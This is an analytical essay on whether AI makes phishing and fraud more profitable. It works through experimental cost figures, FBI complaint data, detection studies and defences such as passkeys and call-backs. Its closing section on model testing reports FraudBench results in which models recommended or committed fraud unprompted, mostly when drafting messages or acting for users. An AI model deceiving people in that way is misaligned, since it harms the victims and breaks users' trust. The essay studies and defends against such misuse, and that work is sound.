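These sizes assume the Harvard click rate. If 10 per cent of targets click, the middle figure rises from 9,878 to about 69,000. In the low case, the attacker loses a fraction of a cent on each message and so never recovers the cost of building the tool. That cost has probably fallen since 2024, now that AI can write much of the software.

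Heiding and colleagues' figures don't support their further claim that, for groups of around 5,000 people, AI is more profitable than a human expert whatever share of clicks leads to payment. At the global wage, the AI saves about $1 per target over the expert, so it takes around 16,000 targets to make up the $16,120. The claim was closer to true in the preprint, which used a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. At that wage, the AI would have become more profitable than the expert at about 6,200 targets.

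The change of wage also matters for the claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. Heiding and colleagues do not show how they calculated this figure. It probably comes from the preprint's results for the Russian wage and the high chance that a click pays, the only case there in which phishing is profitable both for the expert and with AI. Phishing by the expert makes $6.10 an hour and phishing with AI makes $338.60, about 55 times as much.

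Most of that ratio comes from the assumed working times. At one minute per message instead of 30, the attacker sends 30 times as many messages in an hour. Each message earns only about 1.8 times as much profit as the expert's, so the hourly profit is roughly 55 times as high. With a fixed list of targets, an attacker would make at most 1.8 times as much money by using AI, before paying for the tool. An early workshop abstract limited the claim to "larger audiences", but a larger audience doesn't increase the profit per target.

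In the journal version, the same comparison gives a ratio of 36. The middle case at the global wage gives about 82, because the expert's profit there is only $1.20 an hour. These ratios become very large when the smaller profit is close to zero, and they have no useful meaning when it is negative, as the expert's is in every case at US wages.

### The same budget spent two ways

A comparison of clicks for a fixed budget needs fewer assumptions. The Braunschweig AI wrote to 4,010 people for about $120. At a click rate of 10 per cent, that buys about 400 clicks. The same $120 spent on human writing at seven minutes per email would buy:

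- about 30 emails and 7 clicks at the US wage
- about 460 emails and 110 clicks at the global wage.

If 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to a payment, the AI's emails would produce about nine paying victims. The human's would produce about three at the global wage and probably none at the US wage. The AI gets more victims because it sends more emails, although each is less than half as likely to get a click as one of the human's.

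This assumes that the attacker has thousands of suitable people to write to. If there are only 4,010, a human who wrote to all of them would get about 960 clicks, 560 more than the AI. Each extra click would cost about $29 at the US wage and $1.70 at the global one. A click is worth $3.20 in the middle case, so low-paid human writers could be the better investment for a short list, though it is doubtful that someone as skilled as the Braunschweig expert would work for $2.25 an hour.

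For a single valuable target, the cost of writing the message hardly matters. Heiding and colleagues give the example of the 2016 attack on John Podesta, who worked on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. An attacker with such a target would use whichever writer, human or model, was more likely to succeed, even if the message took days to write.

At the other extreme, the main alternative to AI spear phishing is generic phishing, which costs almost nothing to write. In Braunschweig, about 5 per cent of people with public information clicked on the generic email. If sending an email costs 1 cent, as in the Harvard estimate, each click costs about 19 cents with generic phishing and 40 cents with AI spear phishing. An attacker with unlimited addresses would therefore get more clicks per dollar from generic emails. With a limited list, personalising the emails produces extra clicks at about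 65 cents each, which is worth paying if a click brings in $3.20. Cheap personalisation therefore matters most to attackers who have a limited number of targets, such as the staff of one organisation, but too many to write to by hand.

### Costs that remain when text is cheap

Spam filters learn to block addresses that send too many suspicious emails, so attackers have to keep buying new domain names, which cost 1 cent per email in the Harvard estimate. They lose more from the emails that filters block. If the attack takes no human time and has a click rate of 10 per cent, each AI email brings in 32 cents and costs 5, so the attack stays profitable until filters stop about 84 per cent of the messages. The same attack would have lost money against a filter like the one at the Californian healthcare organisation, which at times quarantined nearly all of the simulated phishing.

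Criminals still have to turn a stolen password into money. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that they can steal passwords by the million, but to empty the bank accounts they have to recruit and manage "mules", people who pass stolen money through their own accounts. According to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), many mules don't know what they are involved in, and criminals recruit them through job offers or romance scams. A language model might help with that recruitment, which is another kind of pretexting, but the bank can still freeze the account.

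Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high because they leave out the time needed to turn a click into money. If every click required three and a half minutes of human work at the US wage, the $66-an-hour profit from using AI would disappear. If only the clicks that make money required this work, the attacker could spend about two and a half hours on each one before losing money.

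Some frauds also require long conversations with people who reply, many of whom never pay. Herley used this cost to explain why so many scam emails tell an absurd story about a fortune in Nigeria. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but each reply starts a conversation that takes up the scammer's time. Answering everyone pays only if

d > C / (G + C),

where d is the share of people replying who would eventually pay, C is the cost of a conversation that leads nowhere and G is the net gain from someone who pays. If 1 per cent would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost.

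Suppose each conversation takes $20 worth of a scammer's time and each victim pays $500. A believable email gets 100 replies, and two of those people pay. The scammer takes in $1,000, but the conversations cost $2,000. An absurd email gets only ten replies, from unusually trusting people, and one pays. The scammer takes in $500, spends $200 and keeps $300. The absurd email is more profitable because it deters most of the people who would reply but never pay.

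Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argue in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that language models could remove this limit by taking over the conversations. If a conversation costs 50 cents instead of $20, the believable email makes $950 and the absurd one $495, so a scammer could afford to write to everyone as convincingly as possible. If they are right, cheaper conversations matter more than cheaper emails, and experiments that end when the target clicks don't measure the largest saving. Gressel and colleagues add that with AI, scam operations would not need the crowded compounds that expose them to police raids.

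The 50 cents is an invented figure, and the AI would also have to persuade people about as well as a human does. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tests whether commercial models will run an advance-fee scam, in which the victim pays a small sum for something that never arrives. According to the paper, such a scheme could make money only if the computing is very cheap, most of the conversations are with people who will pay, or each payment is large enough to cover the failures.

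Cheaper conversations with victims would also weaken a countermeasure Herley recommended, sending scammers replies from people who will never pay. In one of Herley's calculations, making real victims ten times as rare reduced the number a scammer could profitably find by a factor of about 1,000. But a fake victim who wastes $20 of a human scammer's time would cost an automated scammer only 50 cents. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* describes the contest that could follow, in which defenders use AI to play convincing victims and scammers use it to screen them out.

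## What real crime shows

If AI makes spear phishing as profitable as the Harvard team's model predicts, criminals should be using it, and crime records should contain some trace of the result. People who look for that trace often mix up four quantities: how often criminals use AI, how many attacks they send, what share of the attacks succeed, and how much money the victims lose. Crime statistics mostly cover the last of these, which depends on several things besides AI:

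reported losses = attacks sent × share that succeed × average loss × share of losses reported

A rise in losses could come from any of the four terms, so it can't show by itself that attacks have become more convincing.

A better test would compare AI's share of the attacks sent with its share of the attacks that worked. If AI wrote 14 per cent of all fraudulent emails but 25 per cent of those that got money, AI-written emails would be succeeding about twice as often as human-written ones, since (0.25/0.75) ÷ (0.14/0.86) ≈ 2. Researchers have a reasonable estimate of AI's share of the emails sent, but its share of the successful ones is much harder to find.

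### How much malicious email AI writes

The estimate comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-filtering company Barracuda. They studied hundreds of thousands of unwanted emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimate that by the end of that period AI was writing at least 51 per cent of spam and 14 per cent of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive, a supplier or a colleague to redirect a payment. The fake roofing firm that writes to a school bursar is an example of this fraud, so the 14 per cent figure is more relevant to spear phishing and pretexting than the widely reported 51 per cent.

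Criminals don't label their emails as AI-written, so the team needed another way to check its detection software. It estimated each detector's false-alarm rate using emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People almost certainly wrote nearly all of those emails, so the team counted any that a detector flagged as AI-written as a false alarm. It also ran the detectors on emails it had generated with AI, to see how many they caught. The team tried three detectors and based its estimates on the most precise one.

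A detector that avoids false alarms will usually miss some AI text, which is why the team says "at least". If the detector flags a share F of all emails, a share f of human-written emails and a share t of AI-written emails, the true AI share is (F − f)/(t − f). With invented rates of 1 per cent for f and 80 per cent for t, an F of 14 per cent would imply a true share of about 16 per cent.

The estimate could also be too low, because the sample contains only emails that Barracuda caught. If polished writing helps emails get past the filters, AI wrote a larger share of the emails that reached their targets. AI's share was still rising in April 2025, so it is probably higher now.

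Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) compares the wording of AI and human emails but reports no clicks, replies or payments, so it does not show whether the AI emails were more persuasive. The AI emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, but they conveyed no more urgency. Barracuda thinks the better English probably makes them more credible. It also found spam emails that seemed to be rewordings of each other, and suggests that attackers were testing which version worked best. That may be right, but rewording also makes it harder for filters to match a message to one they have already blocked.

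Hao concludes that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies", as Wang (2025) reports in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*. The real phishing emails that Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues examined are consistent with this. They dated from September 2023 onwards, when criminals already had ChatGPT, yet models rated fewer than one in ten as personalised. The Harvard and Braunschweig experiments tested AI that researches each target, which still seems to have been a small part of criminals' use of AI in 2025. The true share may be larger if the best-tailored emails go unreported.

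### Five years of complaints and losses

The longest series on losses comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where victims report online crime. The figures below combine its *2023 Internet Crime Report* and *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI counts phishing together with spoofing, which means faking the identity of a sender or caller.

| Year | Phishing and spoofing: complaints | Losses | Business email compromise: complaints | Losses |
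|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 342,494 | $126.4m | 19,954 | $2.40bn |
| 2022 | 321,136 | $160.0m | 21,832 | $2.74bn |
| 2023 | 298,878 | $18.7m | 21,489 | $2.95bn |
| 2024 | 193,407 | $70.0m | 21,442 | $2.77bn |
| 2025 | 191,561 | $215.8m | 24,768 | $3.05bn |

Phishing losses reported to the FBI fell by 88 per cent in 2023, the first full year in which criminals had ChatGPT, then rose more than elevenfold by 2025. Swings this large probably have more to do with a few big cases, or with how the FBI classifies complaints, than with how well the phishing messages are written, so they are weak evidence for or against an effect of AI.

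The fall in phishing complaints is also hard to interpret, because the mix of people complaining has changed. The FBI received 288,355 complaints of all kinds from the United Kingdom in 2023 but only 4,106 in 2025. If most of the British complaints in 2023 were about phishing, they would account for nearly all of that year's phishing total, and phishing complaints from everywhere else would have risen steeply since. The figures for people aged 60 and over fit this explanation: their phishing complaints rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while the total fell by more than a third. But a change in crime alone is unlikely to explain a 17-fold rise in two years, so reporting or recording probably changed for this group too.

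The FBI also assigns each complaint to only one type of crime. Suppose the bursar enters an email password on a phishing page, and the thief then uses the account to redirect a payment. The FBI would record the loss once, probably as business email compromise. The $215.8 million in losses recorded for phishing in 2025 therefore leaves out much of the money that phishing helps criminals steal.

The figures for business email compromise are steadier. Between 2021 and 2025, complaints rose by 24 per cent and losses by 27 per cent, before adjusting for inflation. The average loss rose only slightly, from about $120,000 to $123,000. These figures would probably have risen more if AI had transformed the fraud, but they are compatible with a substantial effect.

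Suppose AI writes a share a of the attacks, and each of these succeeds r times as often as the human-written attack it replaced. If nothing else changes, the number of victims is multiplied by

1 + a(r − 1).

With an AI share of 14 per cent, a doubled success rate would mean 14 per cent more victims. Complaints rose by 16 per cent in 2025, but they also rose by 9 per cent in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. The effect of a doubled success rate would therefore be hard to tell apart from an ordinary yearly rise in complaints.

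A much larger effect should have been visible. In the 2024 Harvard experiment, AI-written emails got 4.7 times as many clicks as reworked spam. If AI had raised the success of business email compromise by that factor, the same calculation would give 52 per cent more victims. Complaints rose by 15 per cent between 2023 and 2025. This is only a weak reason to doubt that AI had made the fraud several times as successful by 2025, because better filters and stricter payment checks could have offset part of a rise.

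Losses also depend on what happens after the deception succeeds. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri received an email that seemed to come from the title company handling the purchase, with instructions to send more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI and the banks froze the money in time. Across 2025, the FBI's recovery team froze 58 per cent of the $1.16 billion at stake in the 3,900 cases it took on. Faster freezes reduce what criminals keep, even if they deceive as many people.

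### Complaints that mention AI

The 2025 report also counts 22,364 complaints that refer to AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all reported losses. These figures may not provide the missing share of successful attacks.

| Crime | Complaints that mention AI | Share of complaints | Losses in those complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3m | 1.0% |
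| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3m | 4.8% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0m | 7.3% |

These numbers can't be AI's true share of successful attacks. If AI wrote 14 per cent of business email compromise attempts but only 0.5 per cent of the successful ones, AI-written emails would succeed about one thirtieth as often as human-written ones, and none of the experiments suggests anything like that. If AI-written attacks succeeded as often as the others, about 3,500 of the 24,768 complaints would have involved one. Only 135 mention AI, about one in 26 of the expected number. The obvious explanation is that victims rarely know whether AI wrote an email.

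The FBI's count can also include complaints in which the scammer did not use AI to deceive the victim. It covers any complaint with "a reference to artificial intelligence", which would presumably include a fake investment scheme that promised profits from an AI trading program. That may be one reason investment fraud makes up 71 per cent of the losses.

Business email compromise cost victims an average of $224,000 in the complaints that mention AI and $122,000 in the rest. This difference doesn't show that AI nearly doubles losses, because victims may be more likely to notice AI in larger frauds. They are probably more likely to notice it when it clones an executive's voice than when it corrects an email, and criminals may save voice cloning for large transfers. Victims who lose more also have more reason to find out how it happened.

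The FBI writes that the gap between AI-related and total losses in investment fraud demonstrates that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". Many victims surely don't realise, but the gap doesn't demonstrate this, because the same gap would appear if most of these scams used no AI.

### What is known about particular operations

Unlike victims, AI companies can read what a criminal asks a model to write, but they seldom find out whether anybody paid. For example, Anthropic reported a network of more than 4,700 AI personas that interacted with 25,000 people, or about five per persona. These figures measure reach. Without knowing how many of the 25,000 sent money, we can't compare the network's success with that of one run by human workers.

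More is known about the success of North Koreans who pose as remote IT workers, because being hired shows that the deception worked. The FBI says North Korea has reportedly sent thousands of people abroad to get such jobs under false pretences, and that complaints helped the bureau identify dozens of victim companies in 2025. Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report describes operatives who used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass interviews and then do the work. They did not seem able to write code or communicate professionally without Claude.

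If Anthropic is right about that, AI gave these operatives real uplift, mainly by doing the job they had to keep up for months to maintain the pretext, rather than by improving the lure. But Anthropic judged the operatives' abilities from their conversations with a chatbot, which people naturally use for things they find difficult. North Korea was also placing workers in such jobs before language models could help much, so AI may have increased the number of people who could do this more than it raised each applicant's chance of being hired.

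Reported losses are a poor measure of employment fraud that uses AI. Victims reported losing almost $13 million to these scams in 2025, including interviews in which an applicant's lip movements did not match the voice. The FBI says these interviews don't seem to cause large direct losses, because the aim is generally to get into a company's network. If the intruders later steal something, the loss may be recorded under another type of crime or not at all.

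In the largest recent theft, hackers used such access to steal $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), Binance said the attackers used a sham interview and a tampered software tool to reach its engineers' computers. The breach began in June and spread through September and October, until the attackers reached the systems of the developers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

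Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers also used an AI tool that belonged to Binance.

The sham interview, however, did not require AI. Fake job interviews are a well-known technique, and a team that spends months on one target can have a person conduct them. The attackers may still have used AI, and an outsider can't tell whether a model helped write the job advert or the messages to the engineers. The theft is therefore no evidence that AI makes pretexts succeed, and only weak evidence against the idea.

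The case does show how much a single theft can distort a trend. The $6.3 billion is about twice the losses that all victims of business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025, and 29 times the losses that victims of phishing reported. If a theft this large were counted under either heading, it would change the total more than better-written emails plausibly could.

### Is criminal use of AI modest, or mostly unseen?

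Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia professors behind the study, says AI-written spam isn't something to worry about as long as it remains text-based (Shein 2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*). Wang reports him saying there is no reason to panic "yet", because effective ways to counter such emails still exist. The slower adoption of AI in business email compromise also suggests that AI was less useful for the more valuable frauds, at least until 2025. A criminal who writes a few short emails to a finance director saves little time by automating them.

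Others think that the visible cases are a small fraction of the total. That is true of victims' complaints, which seem to miss nearly all AI-written email. AI companies also miss cases, since they can't watch criminals who run open models on their own computers. Detection software partly fills both gaps because it analyzes the text, regardless of what the victim knows or who owns the model. But it can't detect AI that chose the target, researched the bursar's school or suggested a pretext for a person to write up. Verizon's finding that the median attacker researched or used AI help for 15 different techniques suggests that such uses are common.

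The two views conflict less than they seem to, because how much criminals use AI is a separate question from how much it improves each attack. Criminals may use AI far more than anyone can count while getting only slightly better results from each attack. The 14 per cent figure is solid evidence that they use it. The crime data are only weak evidence against a several-fold improvement in the success of business email compromise, and they rule out very little else.

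### Data that could isolate AI's effect

Email security companies could get closer to an answer. A company like Barracuda can run an AI-text detector on the malicious emails that got through its filters, and some of its customers know which of those emails led to a stolen password or a payment. Comparing the success rates of AI-written and human-written emails of the same type, sent to similar organisations, would give a ratio much like the ones in the experiments. That ratio could still understate how much AI helps, because criminals choose whether to use it. If the less skilled ones adopted it first, their emails might do no better than the rest, even if AI had improved every one of them.

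Another way to look for AI's effect is to compare fraud across languages. If AI helps foreign criminals mainly by correcting their writing, fraud should have grown fastest in places whose languages they used to write badly. Barracuda says AI may help attackers whose native language differs from their targets', but most recipients in its data were in countries where English is widely spoken.

The FBI's figures contain a hint of such a pattern. Complaints of all kinds from Japan rose about tenfold, from 551 in 2023 to 5,764 in 2025, as the language explanation would predict, while those from Canada rose only from 6,601 to 7,479. But these complaints come only from people who chose to report a crime to a foreign police force, and such numbers can change abruptly for other reasons, as the British figures show. Japanese police or bank records would be a much better source, especially if they separated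 frauds that depend on fluent Japanese from those that don't.

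## Which defences the findings favour

In August 2026, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer*, an advice column for journalists, argued that AI makes phishing more effective but leaves the main defences largely the same. That is true of defences that don't depend on how a message is written. Language models have removed the clumsy English that used to give many fraudulent emails away. But checking the sender's domain and phoning the company's office still help, because a language model doesn't give an attacker control of the company's domain or phone line.

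### Filters that read the message

The email filter at the university in Braunschweig flagged only one of 3,949 phishing emails. Czybik and colleagues think this was because the emails read much like ordinary correspondence. They add that the sender names could have revealed the campaign, since the system used the same invented senders for thousands of people. But a filter can learn such a pattern only once the campaign has started, and an attacker can change the names.

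Reuse may also explain why Microsoft's filter did so much better against the simulated phishing in California. Those emails came from a training company's template library, so the filter may have processed similar ones before.

Language models can also filter phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet the sender's address, subject and text of 381 emails and asked how likely each was to be suspicious. At a threshold of 50 per cent, it caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97 per cent), including all 51 that AI had written for the Harvard recruits. The ten it missed were all everyday phishing emails. GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the 363, so the choice of model greatly affects detection.

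Claude's explanations of why emails were suspicious often included the sender's address, so it may not have relied on the prose alone, although a model's explanation is weak evidence of what influenced it. Heiding and colleagues could have tested whether the address mattered by giving the same emails more plausible addresses.

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether detection depends on bad writing. They took 189 phishing emails that three models had caught and had GPT-4o reword them in more professional English. Claude Sonnet 4 then missed 24 and GPT-4o missed eight. Grok-3 still caught them all but also flagged far more legitimate mail than the others.

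Another approach is to detect AI authorship. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites a study of about 9,000 staff that reported a 98.96 per cent success rate at identifying AI-written phishing. Even a perfect detector of AI writing would be a poor fraud filter, because honest people also use AI to write emails. The roofing firm's real accounts office, for example, might use it to polish an invoice reminder.

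### False alarms when phishing is rare

Claude raised no false alarms in the Harvard test, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to about 15 per cent. A detector that wrongly flags 15 per cent of legitimate mail would still clear all 18 emails about one time in twenty (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05). To show that the rate was below 0.1 per cent, the team would have needed about 3,000 legitimate emails with no false alarms.

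That range makes an enormous difference in a real inbox. If a share b of all mail is phishing, and a filter catches a share r of it and wrongly flags a share f of everything else, the share of alarms that are correct is

br / (br + (1 − b)f).

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 emails are phishing and the filter catches 97 of them:

| False-alarm rate | Legitimate emails flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
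|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 99 | 49% |
| 15% | 1,485 | 6% |

At a 15 per cent false-alarm rate, staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Even a 1 per cent rate would produce many false alarms in a large organisation. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest would mean about 150,000 false alarms a month, or six or seven for each of its 23,000 employees.

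Recent tests suggest false alarms are a serious problem when language models detect phishing on their own. On 170 legitimate English emails, Hasan and colleagues recorded false-alarm rates of 2.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 10 per cent for GPT-4o and 24 per cent for Grok-3. If 1 per cent of the emails in an inbox were phishing, a 2.4 per cent rate would make about seven in ten alarms false, even if the model caught every attack. Claude's rate rose to 24 per cent when the team translated the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi.

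Hasan and colleagues also ran a test in which 10 per cent of the mail was phishing, and between 34 and 84 per cent of alarms were correct. Those figures need some caution because the paper gives some detection rates as 97.5 per cent, which would mean detecting 19.5 of the test's 20 phishing emails.

A filter can look far better in a test than it would be in use if too many of the test emails are phishing. The best detector in *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) caught 98 per cent of phishing, and 71 per cent of its alarms were correct. But nearly half of the 1,500 emails were phishing. The published figures imply 290 false alarms on 760 legitimate emails, so if 1 per cent of emails were phishing, only about one alarm in 40 would be correct. The detectors saw a summary of each email instead of its full text, which probably hurt their performance. The summary included the number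 of spelling mistakes, which AI can reduce to zero.

*PhreshPhish* (2025) found the same effect with phishing websites. Every detector's alarms became less reliable as the share of phishing pages fell towards 0.05 per cent.

### Filters that check the sender

Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *PiMRef*, built a filter that largely ignores writing quality. It identifies the organisation the sender claims to represent and checks whether the email came from one of that organisation's official domains. If it didn't, and the email asks the reader to do something, the filter raises an alarm. A message claiming to be from a roofing firm would fail the domain check if it came from a domain the firm doesn't own, however well a model had written it.

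The detector PiMRef caught 86 per cent of 14,672 AI-written spear-phishing emails and wrongly flagged 0.81 per cent of legitimate ones. At those rates, about half its alarms would be correct in an inbox where 1 per cent of emails are phishing. In a test on 12,289 real emails, 90 per cent of its alarms were correct, but some of those emails came from spam feeds and decoy accounts, so the share of phishing was probably higher than in an ordinary inbox.

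The check works only if the sender claims to be someone else. An invented conference with its own matching domain, like some of the senders in Braunschweig, might pass. So would an email from the roofing firm's real account if a criminal had hijacked it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that detecting hijacked accounts requires other evidence, such as a change in the sender's usual behaviour. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) proposes a similar approach, which gives a language model some of the recipient's past legitimate mail and the domain's reputation to reduce false alarms.

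### Training staff

Training people to look for spelling mistakes will probably become less useful as those mistakes disappear. The best evidence on workplace training predates most AI phishing and was already discouraging.

Ho and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health in 2023. The organisation divided them at random into five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. People in the control group who clicked saw an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either written advice or an interactive exercise, and the content of both was either general or about the email they had clicked on.

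Averaged over the ten emails, the click rate was about 13.8 per cent without training and 12.0 per cent with it. The gap of roughly 1.7 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is of little practical help. An attacker who emailed 1,000 people would get about 120 clicks instead of 138, and one click may be enough. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once. Training made almost no difference to the most successful email, about holiday policy, which suggests it may do little against plausible AI-written messages.

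Employees completed only 24 per cent of the training sessions, and more than half the sessions ended within ten seconds. Afterwards, employees who had finished an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on a phishing link than those who had seen one without finishing it. This may be because more careful people finish such exercises, although those who finished the written advice showed no similar benefit. The compulsory annual course didn't seem to help, since employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

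Much of the evidence in favour of training comes from academic laboratory studies. Volunteers in these studies sometimes spent 15 minutes on the material, which few employees would do. Several workplace studies found that click rates fell over time but had no untrained group, so the later emails may just have been easier to spot. Figures from Pistachio have the same weakness, and the company sells training, so it benefits from a good result.

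Baillon and colleagues reduced clicks by 7 points with three informational emails at a Dutch ministry. This result is more persuasive because their experiment had a control group and did not use a vendor's customers. People may mostly need a reminder. Ho and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lain and colleagues in which training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning staff about the consequences of failing another test. An earlier study by Lain and colleagues, of 14,000 employees, found that training made people more likely to fail.

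Czybik and colleagues recommend adding personalised examples to training, which is sensible but untested. Teaching people firm rules may be more useful, because they work even if the caller sounds convincing. In the phone experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues, the AI succeeded much less often with participants who had been told which information never to give to unknown callers.

### Why a passkey fails on a fake site

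A passkey replaces a password with a secret code stored on a phone, computer or small hardware key. It protects an account even after its owner has clicked on a phishing link:

1. When the bursar sets up a passkey, the phone creates a linked pair of codes, one private and one public. It sends the public code to the school's email service, keeps the private one and records the service's web address.
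2. At each login, the service sends a random number. The browser passes this to the phone, together with the address of the page requesting the login. Once the bursar unlocks the phone, it uses the private code to sign the number, and the service checks the signature with the public code.
3. A fake login page has a different address, even if it looks identical. The phone finds no passkey for that address, so it signs nothing. The bursar can't type in the private code by mistake, because the phone never displays it.
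4. The criminal may try to forward a random number from the real service. This fails too, because the browser still passes on the fake page's address.

A code sent by text message gives weaker protection, because the bursar can type it into the fake page and the criminal can enter it on the real one seconds later. Ho and colleagues favour hardware keys, or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct domain, over more training. Password managers are weaker than hardware keys, since the bursar can still copy the password into the fake page.

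At the financial firm Weinz and colleagues tested, one in ten recipients of the AI-written email gave away a password. If the firm had used only passkeys, the recipients would have had no password to give away. But many services keep a password as a backup, which a phishing page can still collect. Passkeys also don't protect against an infected attachment or a caller who persuades the IT help desk to reset an account.

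Organisations therefore need to limit what a criminal can do with one account. Czybik and colleagues recommend giving each account only the access its owner needs, dividing up the network and watching for intrusions. In its announcement of the study, BIFOLD advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts.

### Payments and phone calls

The fake roofing firm doesn't need the bursar's password, because the bursar can log in securely with a passkey and still send the money to the wrong account.

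A call back is a better defence here. Before changing the firm's bank details, the bursar rings a number from the original contract, not one from the email, and asks whether the change is real. The criminal may control the email conversation, and perhaps the firm's email account, but probably not its phone line. If the request comes by phone in a familiar voice, the bursar should still hang up and ring the person's usual number, because AI can clone voices. Calling back fails if the criminal has already changed the number in the school's records, so changes to contact details need checking too.

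A call to check a change of bank details costs far less than the fraud it could prevent. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, a five-minute call costs about $2.90. The average business email compromise loss reported to the FBI in 2025 was about $123,000, so the calls would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss in about 43,000 changes. Smaller frauds may often go unreported, so the true average is probably lower, but even a $5,000 loss would cover more than 1,700 calls.

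Requiring a second person to approve large payments also helps, provided that person checks something independently. Suppose a fraudulent request would fool a school's bursar 20 per cent of the time, and its head teacher equally often. If they judge it independently, it gets past both 4 per cent of the time. If the head teacher approves whatever the bursar has approved, it still succeeds 20 per cent of the time. AI makes it easy to send the head teacher a matching story, so the second approver should confirm that somebody made the verification call instead of just rereading the email.

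Software could also warn people during a call. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a project involving the Korean National Police Agency, tested this by playing a simulated scam call to 98 people who knew it might be fraudulent. When the caller asked for financial information, people who had received AI warnings throughout scored about one point higher on a suspicion scale than those who had received none. A single warning worked nearly as well. The study measured suspicion, not whether people would have paid.

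False alarms are also a problem here. Kim and colleagues tested models on equal numbers of scam conversations and legitimate police calls. Their figures imply that three commercial models wrongly flagged an average of nearly half the legitimate calls, while the team's best specially trained model flagged about 2 per cent. Calling back doesn't require software to judge whether a call is a scam.

### Publishing less personal information

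Czybik and colleagues advise organisations to publish fewer personal details, although the people with the longest profiles clicked least on the AI-written emails in the study. This suggests that the amount of information is a poor measure of the danger. It doesn't show that publishing more makes anyone safer, because people with long profiles probably differ from their colleagues in other ways.

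The kind of information seems to matter more. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, the odds that people said they would click rose by about 28 per cent with each added level of work detail. The most detailed emails mentioned a coworker and a shared project. Removing an old conference biography may achieve little if the staff page still shows who works with whom.

Removing personal information completely would have protected people from the Braunschweig system's personalised emails, but not from generic phishing. Universities and public bodies also have good reasons to publish names and contact details, as Czybik and colleagues acknowledge.

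Heiding and colleagues suggest first removing public information that is useful to attackers but not to the person it describes. A school's website could keep the bursar's name and phone number, so that parents and suppliers can get in touch, but leave out which firm is repairing the gym roof and who approves its invoices.

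## How AI models are tested for this risk

Developers can also try to prevent AI-written fraud by checking, before they release a model, whether it would help with phishing. They and outside evaluators count how often the model refuses, have another model score its messages, have it try to deceive a simulated victim, or run trials with people. Tests without human participants are practical to repeat for every new model, but they don't measure whether a real person would be deceived.

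### Why refusals are a weak measure

In a refusal test, evaluators send a model harmful requests and count how many it turns down. Developers publish the results in a system card, a document that describes their tests of a new model. In a 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic also found that adding safety instructions to its chat product improved the handling of harmful requests, so a refusal rate depends on the product as well as the model.

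Phishing is especially hard for a model to refuse because the text itself can be innocent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, reproduces an email that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote with the Harvard team's phishing tool. The email mentions the recipient's recent paper, invites them to join a research project, and gives a link and a deadline. A real research coordinator could send the same email. Only the sender's intentions and the page behind the link make it phishing, and a model asked to write it may have no information about either.

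The letter to the school bursar is also ambiguous, because roofing firms do sometimes change banks and have to tell their customers. A model that refused to write such letters would turn away many honest firms to avoid occasionally helping a thief. Evaluators can remove the ambiguity by stating a criminal purpose in the request, but then they are testing how the model responds to people who disclose that purpose.

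A model's willingness to deceive also depends on its role. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested 20 models in situations based on 159 American court cases, where they could mislead someone but were not instructed to. Without added pressure, the models recommended or committed fraud in 3.0 per cent of cases when advising a user, 14.7 per cent when drafting a message and 21.4 per cent when acting on the user's behalf. A test limited to advice would have missed most of this fraud. The cases involved business fraud, such as hiding an investigation from clients, and the rates measure how often models were willing to deceive, not whether the deception would have succeeded.

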